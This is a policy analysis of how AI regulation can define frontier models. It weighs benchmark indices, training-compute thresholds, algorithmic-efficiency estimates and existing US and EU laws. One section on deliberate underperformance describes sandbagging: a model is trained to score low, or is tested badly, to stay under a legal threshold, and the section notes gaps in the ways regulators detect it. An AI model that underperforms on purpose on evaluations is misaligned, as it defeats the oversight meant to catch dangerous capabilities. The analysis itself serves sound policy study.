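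A regulator could use these links to keep a threshold when it retires a benchmark. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A legal threshold of 140 would correspond to an expected score of 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. If WeirdML became unusable, the regulator could keep the threshold at 140 and work out the equivalent score on another benchmark.

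The slopes also help explain why some benchmarks saturate faster. A model needs to gain about 35 points on the combined score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in that range more clearly, but models pass through it sooner.

Because the formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty score would fit the data equally well. So would multiplying all the scores by a positive number and dividing the slopes by the same number. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike the JRC formula, the scale has no maximum, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as long as some models have been tested on both old and new ones.

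### What the links depend on

The index reduces capability to a single number, and among the most advanced models it can leave out larger differences than it measures. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives general scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch uses only software benchmarks, Astra scores 164 and Fable scores 167. A threshold of 165 would catch only Astra on the general index and only Fable on the software index.

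Linking benchmarks also requires enough models that have been tested on more than one of them. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Anthropic built its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the two sets. A regulator that relied on secret benchmarks would have the same problem unless it also tested many publicly known models on them.

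Errors accumulate along a chain of links. If each link had an independent error of about 3 points, a comparison across four links would have an error of about 6. The content of the tests can also change along the chain. The index includes both older question-answering tests and newer tests in which models carry out long tasks, so a rise from 130 to 160 counts as progress in one ability only if both kinds of test measure that ability.

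Scores near 0% or 100% are less reliable for linking benchmarks because small changes in them have a large effect on the estimated gap between models. In the example above, lowering Y's score on the old benchmark from 80% to 79% would change the gap between X and Y by 0.6 points, but lowering it from 99% to 98% would change the gap by 7 points. A score of 100% would make the gap infinite, so Epoch treats it as 99.9%. In the example, that would put Y 69 points above X, while treating it as 99% would give 46. Epoch's real calculation combines many scores, so a single score usually has less effect than it does here, but Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the value substituted for 100% does affect the index.

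Almost every model does badly on new benchmarks at first, which leaves their difficulty uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the method probably overestimates it. The index's difficulty estimates are therefore least certain for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most for ranking the newest models.

### Scores that change without new tests

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch's *FAQ* says that these changes may be slight and that Epoch may also revisit the two fixed points.

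Suppose that, before scaling, GPT-5 is 2.0 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a newer model is 3.6 units above Sonnet. Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so each unit equals 10 points and the newer model scores 166. If new results reduce GPT-5's lead over Sonnet to 1.9 units, the two fixed scores stay the same, but each unit now equals about 10.5 points. The newer model's score rises to about 168, although its own results and its lead over Sonnet in units have not changed.

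In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro for first place on Epoch's index, by 161 to 160, among 198 models. The index now covers 264. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's move to a Bayesian method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch now publishes a range for each model that has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

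Correcting old scores as better evidence arrives makes sense for research, but a company needs to know whether its model is above a legal threshold, and that should not depend on a correction to GPT-5's score. A law could use one edition of the index to classify every model released before the next edition. It would also have to specify whether a model crosses the threshold when its central estimate does, or only when its whole range does. With a threshold of 165, a model with an estimate of 166 and a range from 163 to 169 would cross it under the first rule but not the second.

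### Deliberate underperformance

Developers currently want high benchmark scores because high scores attract customers. If a high score also brought legal duties, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to score lower. It could train the model to do worse on the test, which Hobbhahn and colleagues call strategic underperformance, or test a capable model badly, which they call strategic underelicitation. AI researchers call both sandbagging.

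The cut-offs in the JRC proposal would make it easier to score low on purpose. Without them, a developer whose model had o3-mini's results could get below GPT-4o's combined score by failing on GPQA-diamond alone, but that result would have to fall from 66% to below 2%, which would look absurd. With the first cut-off, the developer would only need to lower the MMLU-Pro result from 79% to just under 65%, and the model would skip all the other tests.

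Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage developers from deliberately lowering their scores, since a low score suggests a poor product. That is plausible for a large drop on a benchmark that customers follow, but much less so for a drop of two or three points or for a benchmark that customers no longer follow. A developer could also advertise a score obtained with elaborate prompts and tools and report a lower one from the simple set-up that the regulator prescribes, and customers would see nothing unusual in the difference.

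They would also ban developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. A regulator could compare results on public and hidden questions to identify a model that fails only on questions it was trained on. But a developer could make the model worse at a whole subject without using any test questions, which would lower its scores on public and hidden questions alike.

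Detailed instructions are the main defence against poor testing. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, the JRC proposal requires the model to reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and for most of them it requires the average of three runs. Tests in which a model uses tools are harder to standardise, and Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that underelicitation may be easier there. It could also be difficult to prove that a developer did it on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues' own data include a very low score for DeepSeek-R1, a capable model, that they got by accident. A developer who deliberately set too short a limit on answers could get the same result and call it a mistake.

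If the regulator got a substantially better score using the methods the developer claimed to use, the regulator's score would replace the developer's. This is the strongest countermeasure because it does not require proof of intent, but it has two gaps. The rule as written does not cover a better score that the regulator gets with different methods, such as better tools. And if the developer trained the model to do badly, repeating the same test will give the same low score. To find the hidden ability, the regulator might have to fine-tune the model, which requires much more access and skill than running a benchmark.

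An index is harder to manipulate downwards if it is based on tests run by people other than the developer. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings, so one badly run test has little effect if someone else runs it well. It also uses its own evaluations and independent leaderboards to reduce the effect of developers publishing only their best results, and these sources would also help if developers published only their worst. But most outsiders can test a model only after its release, so a regulator that wanted a score earlier would have to rely on the developer or secure access for its own testers.

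## How long a compute threshold keeps its meaning

Training compute is a durable measure, as Heim and Koessler claim. Unlike a benchmark, it never needs a new set of questions, though regulators may have to revise the rules on which operations count.

What 10^25 operations can produce does change. Developers keep finding better architectures, training methods and data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

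C(t) = C₀ / r^t

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start. Published estimates of r give very different results for a capability that took 10^25 operations when lawmakers set the threshold:

| Fall per year | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
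| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model trained with 1/27 of the threshold compute could match the original 10^25 models after three years. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million. At that price, the compute for such a model would cost about $260,000, or $32,000 at the 6× rate, even if chip prices did not fall. More and more models of the kind a fixed threshold was meant to cover therefore fall below it.

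A single A100 chip running at peak speed could perform the 4.6 × 10^19 operations in the last row in less than two days. It is hard to believe that anyone will train a model of that class on one chip in that time, so a rate observed for a year or two can't simply be extended to three.

### Where the 3× estimate comes from

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

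L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The researchers also assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, and that both extras grow exponentially with time. A 2023 model then has an "effective" size and an "effective" dataset, both larger than the real ones. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, this would have the same effect as doubling compute every 8 months.

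In the real data, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. People usually round this to 3. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a later recalculation with updated data, which widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

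The rate Ho and colleagues estimate implies a compute saving of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but they found no saving of even 10,000 times in their data. Some newer methods help only in large training runs, and older architectures can be more efficient in small ones. They see no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one, which is another reason to distrust the figures in the lower right of the table.

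### Faster estimates

In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated efficiency from the combined capability scores behind Epoch's index, which reflect more than text prediction. The method assumes a straight-line relation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes from the same family, because they share most of their methods. They then calculated b for other models and measured how fast it rose.

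If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability, and models trained with equal compute improve by 8 points a year, the yearly gain in efficiency is 10^(8/10), or about 6×. If tenfold compute adds only 6 points, the gain is 10^(8/6), or about 22×. The result depends heavily on k, the number of points a tenfold increase in compute adds, and the main estimate of k came from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The main result was a gain of 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50× across model families. According to Epoch AI, a simpler regression gave 20×, and direct comparisons of models with similar capability gave about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

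The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across levels is 16× a year, and an average using the author's own weights is about 60×.

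The individual rates behind those figures run from about 2× to about 30,000×. The highest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, but MIRI's analysis acknowledges that nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which critics of the method suspected of distorting the results, lowered the weighted average to 44× but left the median at 16×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of between 2× and 200×.

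As a check, the analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. Taken alone, this comparison would imply that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls 40-fold a year. But the newer model generates long chains of reasoning, and the extra tokens make it more expensive to run, so higher inference compute offsets part of the saving in training compute.

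### What the rates measure

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure is based on pre-training loss, while the higher figures are based on benchmark scores, which post-training also improves. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Developers can also train specifically for benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is on other tasks.

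It also matters whether an analysis includes distilled models. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone* excludes the ones that can be identified, because their compute does not include the teacher's. MIRI includes them because it aims to measure "catch-up", meaning how quickly a capability that one developer has reached becomes available for less compute. This differs from how far improved methods advance the most capable models, which is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have done with far more compute than anyone gave them.

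Catch-up is the right quantity for a regulator worried about a fixed level of capability, because a small model with dangerous skills is just as dangerous if it learned them from a teacher model. MIRI's estimate is noisy, but it is meant to measure catch-up, while the better-known 3× figure leaves much of it out.

Progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares current methods with the LSTM, the architecture that language models used before the transformer. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives more than 20,000 times, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, which used 10^18 operations. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters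 and data. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the measured progress came from developers scaling up methods that work best at scale, and someone who kept to small runs would have gained much less. It would then be much more plausible for the compute needed for a given capability to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 operations than to 10^21.

Selection bias can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods also use more compute, an analysis will credit the compute with some of what the methods achieved, and the estimate will be too low. If they use less, it will be too high, as *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains. Epoch AI accepts that this bias could make its estimates of the rate of progress several times too high.

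Independent guesses cluster near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the rate at about 4× in 2025, and a study of falling prices for AI use, which found about 3×. Epoch AI's review offers a guess of 10× for all of training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 50×. Over three years, an annual rate of 2× would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 8, and a rate of 50× would reduce it by a factor of 125,000. Lawmakers can be confident that the meaning of a compute threshold will drift, but they cannot work out today what the threshold should be in 2029.

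### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Fourteen months later DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate, a tenth as much. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers only the Llama model, even though the DeepSeek model is stronger. In MIRI's data, the DeepSeek model scores 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and the Llama model scores between 25 and 30.

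The comparison somewhat favors the newer model. The index gives a lot of weight to recent kinds of task, such as using tools, and it scores reasoning models at their highest effort. The compute estimates also mostly cover pre-training. But DeepSeek would have needed another 6.2 × 10^24 operations of later training to reach the threshold, which is more than it used for pre-training. According to the analysis, later training probably added less than 10% for the vast majority of these models.

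The same amount of training compute can now produce a more capable model than it once did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU.

Other differences in compute efficiency have little to do with the passage of time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. This gap is better explained by a difference in how efficiently the two companies used compute than by a month of progress, since a fivefold saving every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. Epoch also thinks that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5 by about as much as the most capable models usually gain in a year.

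A regulator can correct for drift by lowering the threshold, but no single threshold can correct for differences in how much compute developers use to reach the same capability. Any threshold between the compute of GPT-5 and that of Grok 4 would cover one and miss the other, although the two are equally capable. If such differences are usually around fivefold, compute will still reliably separate a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^24, and will be unreliable only for models fairly close to the threshold. Distillation can produce much larger differences. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute.

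### Hooker's objection and the reply

Most of these models did not exist when Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She points out that better data can replace some of the compute, and that small models increasingly beat large ones. She adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. In her view, a fixed threshold is likely to fail because the relationship changes so quickly.

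Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count. For instance, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. This is evidence against compute thresholds only if the smaller model also took less compute to train, and a small model can take more compute than a large one if it trains on enough text. By the usual formula, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23.

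Heim and Koessler accept that the capabilities a compute threshold corresponds to will change as methods improve, but they think the change will probably be gradual. They also argue that a developer who cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. They see more efficient methods as natural progress, which regulators can follow by updating the threshold, rather than as evasion. They expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental, and unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

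The argument about fixed methods is a good answer to the worry about evasion but a poor answer to Hooker's objection, because a law applies across companies and years, and methods vary across both. The comparison between Llama and DeepSeek involves such a change in methods.

The link between compute and capability has drifted gradually by engineering standards but very fast for a legislature. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6× a year, or tenfold in 15 months. No single event has broken the link, and within a family of models more compute still improves capability. The prediction about leapfrogging has held up less well, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp overtook a model with ten times its compute, though better pre-training and data probably contributed as well as post-training.

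Hooker was right that a fixed compute threshold would soon select the wrong models, and evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened that part of her case. But that evidence does not show that compute is a poor indicator of capability, because compute can remain a strong influence on capability while the amount needed for any given capability falls. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language modelling up to 2023 to larger models and datasets, and only 5% to 40% to better algorithms.

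The case for thresholds holds up better against this drift if they are used only to decide which models to test first. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, argues that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so those models should be tested first. Copies trained with less compute come later, and the article deliberately leaves open how the law should deal with them. Distillation fits this order, since a teacher model must have an ability before a student model can learn it. However, the article also relies on the claim that the leading models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is a counterexample, since it was a leading model trained with less compute than Grok 4 or GPT-4.5. A threshold used for early warning therefore has to be low enough to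 include efficient developers as well as the largest training runs.

Heim and Koessler's own paper contains some evidence against a sharp contrast in durability between training compute and capability benchmarks. It ends with a table that rates eleven metrics on several features, including how often they would need updating, where training compute and capability evaluations are both rated "Medium". Heim and Koessler call the table a first-pass ranking, so it is weak evidence, but the equal ratings do not fit easily with their remark that compute is durable and benchmarks quickly go out of date.

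The ratings and the remark are compatible if the ratings are about thresholds, since the remark is about the measure. Heim and Koessler want regulators to review at least every couple of months whether to change a compute threshold, which is more often than the six-monthly review the JRC proposal suggests for its benchmark score. Each update would still take less work for compute than for benchmarks, but this evidence doesn't clearly show that compute needs updates less often.

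### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to account for better methods by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency over some reference methods. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations, using methods five times as efficient as those of 2023, the model's effective compute is 10^25 operations relative to 2023. A threshold in these units would seem to keep its meaning as methods improve.

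The fivefold gain, however, depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the new methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3, and the compute needed to reach a given score on a mathematics benchmark by a factor of 30. The same model then has an effective compute of 6 × 10^24 by the first measure, below the EU's threshold, or 6 × 10^25 by the second, above it. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or on when in a model's life to apply it. It is also unclear which prompting techniques the test should allow.

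The apparent contribution of better algorithms also depends on how difficult the chosen standard is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that old methods can reach an easy standard with modest extra compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. For a hard standard, old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the improvement. The size of the training run can matter too. If the gain from using transformers instead of LSTMs is 6 times in a small run and 26 times in a larger one, no single multiplier is correct for both.

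When effective compute is measured separately for each model, it is the amount of compute that the reference methods would have needed to match the model's performance, so it doesn't depend on the compute used to train the model. If the methods of 2023 would have needed 10^25 operations to score 70% on a benchmark, every model that scores 70% has an effective compute of 10^25 operations, whether its developer used 10^23 or 10^26. A threshold in effective compute is therefore a benchmark score threshold expressed in different units, and it has the same problems with saturation, contamination and deliberate underperformance.

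MIRI's analysis, for example, forecast that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with only about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. This forecast can be checked only if a score of 65 means the same in 2026 as it did in 2025, but the author expected the benchmarks in the index to change.

A regulator could avoid testing each model by applying one average rate of efficiency improvement to every model. If that rate were 3× a year, the regulator would multiply the training compute of a model built three years after the reference date by 27. But this has the same effect as dividing an ordinary compute threshold by 27, and it treats GPT-5 and Grok 4 as equally efficient.

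Heim and Koessler recognize most of these difficulties. They write that effective compute is only as good a guide to risk as the performance measure behind it, and they advise against using it in regulation for now, though they find it promising. Companies are better placed to use it internally, because they know their own methods and can run the necessary comparisons. The paper's table rates how often effective compute would need updating as "Low to medium", slightly better than training compute. The threshold itself might change less often, but only because someone would keep remeasuring the gain in efficiency.

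## What existing laws measure and how they update it

The EU, California and New York all set legal thresholds in training compute, with no adjustment for better methods. They combine compute with other criteria in different ways, and they differ in who can change the threshold and when. A US executive order of June 2026 omits compute and relies on a secret test of hacking ability.

### The EU's presumption

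Under the EU AI Act, the legal test is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk", which carries extra duties, if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

Because of the presumption, a company whose model is above the threshold has to make the case against classification. It must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the threshold or is going to cross it. Under Article 52(2), it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. Below the threshold there is no presumption, so in practice the Commission usually has to make the case for classification.

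A model below the threshold can still come under the extra duties. Benchmarks or other technical tools may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. For designations, Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related quantities such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
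- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives these criteria no weights, so a company can't calculate in advance whether its model will qualify. The JRC score was an attempt to make at least the capability part calculable. The list still lets the Commission reach models that the compute threshold misses. It could, for instance, consider designating DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp based on its benchmark results or number of users.

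The EU uses one number to sort models quickly and many to decide hard cases. This works as long as there are few hard cases. If, in a few years, ordinary models routinely take more than 10^25 operations to train, many companies will ask for an exception that the Act reserves for unusual models.

### Changing the EU's number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Article sets no timetable for reviews.

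The European Commission text also leaves open whether the threshold should go up or down. It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the rule is meant only for the most advanced models.

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still on the Commission's website in late November, has the original 10^25 threshold and no list of benchmarks. A regulation amending the Act entered into force that same day. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

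### An industry request for a second route

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. But it also warned that a compute threshold can overlook large gains achieved with relatively little compute. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second.

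The submission argues that capability evaluations are the best metric but that companies can't yet rely on them. Benchmarks saturate, new ones quickly replace them, and nobody has standardised how to run them, so a law based on them would leave companies unsure of their status under it. The submission therefore proposes keeping compute as the metric for now and letting companies choose a capability-based route instead.

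An alternative measure that only the company can invoke can only shrink the rule's coverage. Suppose one company has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations that gets excellent benchmark scores, and another has trained a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25. If each can choose between compute and benchmarks, the first will rely on compute and the second on benchmarks, and neither will have extra duties unless the Commission steps in.

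Benchmark turnover is also less of a problem for an exemption than for a general rule. A company seeking an exemption needs a benchmark that works at the time of its application, and even a saturated benchmark can show that a model is weak.

The submission also proposes relaxing a comparison in the draft code of practice that accompanied the Act. The draft let developers skip some safety work on a model derived from one they had already assessed. One condition was that the new model score no higher than the original on any advanced general benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. Under the proposal, the new model would only have to score no higher in a majority of relevant categories. The submission suggests six: general reasoning, science and mathematics, spatial understanding, reasoning over long texts, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering.

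Under that proposal, a model could score lower in four categories, gain 20 points in both autonomy and software engineering, and still pass. Those two gains could make it much better at hacking. The draft's other conditions might stop such a model, since the developer also had to show that the changes were not meant to increase general capabilities and would not create foreseeable new risks. But on its own, a test based on the majority of categories is a poor way to detect a gain in one dangerous field.

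### Compute and revenue in the US states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it, among other duties. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

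New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue values and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier safety statutes.

Revenue is a second dimension, and it measures the developer rather than the model. It indicates reasonably well whether a company can afford audits and lawyers, and roughly how many people use its products. It is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has few customers.

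California checks compute and revenue separately, so it doesn't have to decide how many dollars are worth one operation. Adding revenue therefore doesn't bring back the problem of weighing chemistry against hacking. A law needs a yes-or-no answer, not a ranking of every model, so it can use several quantities that have no common unit. How the law combines them matters more. California requires both high compute and high revenue for its heavier duties, so each added condition makes the group smaller. In the EU, a model can qualify through either the compute presumption or designation, so each added route makes the group larger.

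The dollar threshold also goes out of date much more slowly than the compute threshold. With inflation of 3% a year, $500 million would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, that compute falls by a quarter in about two months.

California's legislature kept the power to change the numbers in SB 53, so they stay the same until it passes an amendment. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, which is frequent by the standards of legislation. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. Training compute has these practical strengths, so the department would need a strong reason to recommend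 benchmarks instead.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a third quantity, spending on AI development. It starts from the same 10^26 operations as California and then sorts developers by revenue and spending, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

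Every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Large ones would also need a published risk framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously. Here is how four invented developers would fare:

| Developer | Largest model (operations) | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | California | FRONTIER Act |
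|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion | Large | Very large |
| K | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | $90 million | $2 billion | Basic duties | Large |
| L | 2 × 10^26 | None | None | $4 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| M | 4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $40 billion | $15 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

L spends twice as much as K and trains equally large models, but has lighter duties under the federal bill because it hasn't started selling anything. Neither law covers M, a huge company with an efficient model. All four would fall under the EU's presumption if they put their models on the European market.

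Capability plays no part in deciding which developers the bill covers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do, but that is true only of some later steps. The compute threshold also limits the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could suspend such a model only if it is a frontier model, so the power would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

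An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This limit fits poorly with the bill's own criteria, under which the Under Secretary must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, and must take better algorithms into account. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would take about 2.8 × 10^24 by a first review two years later. Only Congress could lower the threshold to match. The limit would, however, assure small developers that no official could extend the law to them by regulation.

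The bill does provide for updating benchmarks at the later stage, when outside bodies assess the very large developers. Each body would need a plan for keeping its benchmarks and methods in line with new technology, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if those methods became obsolete. This makes specialists responsible for replacing benchmarks, without changing the law's definitions. It also follows the division of labour that Heim and Koessler recommend.

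Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Saxena reported that Obernolte told an audience in September he hoped for a hearing in November. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. The original would displace the state laws on frontier safety, replacing California's annual review with a federal review every two years that can only raise the numbers. Trahan's version would override only less stringent state laws. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring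 sees bipartisan interest in several areas but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

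Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

Limiting the test to one field makes it much easier to design. The agency doesn't have to decide how a gain in biology compares with a gain in hacking, and it already has experts in the subject. Many results are also easy to check, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. Cyber capability still has several parts, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through a network undetected, so the NSA has to decide how to combine them. But the weak correlations in *Safetywashing* suggest that a general score can miss what the direct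 test measures.

The test's drawback is that it covers only hacking ability. The order would not apply to a model with expert knowledge of biological viruses but no ability to hack.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Keeping the questions secret makes the test useful for longer because models are less likely to have trained on them, but the agencies will still have to write harder tasks as models improve. Hickok (2026) adds, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, that a public test would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

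These reasons justify hiding the questions more than hiding the threshold. A driving examiner can publish the pass mark without publishing the questions. Hiding the threshold makes it harder for developers to aim just below it, but it also stops them from checking their own models. A company knows before training whether its next model will exceed a compute threshold, but it cannot tell whether the model will qualify under the order, so it does not know whether to allow another 30 days before release. It can ask the government, but only by sharing information about an unreleased model.

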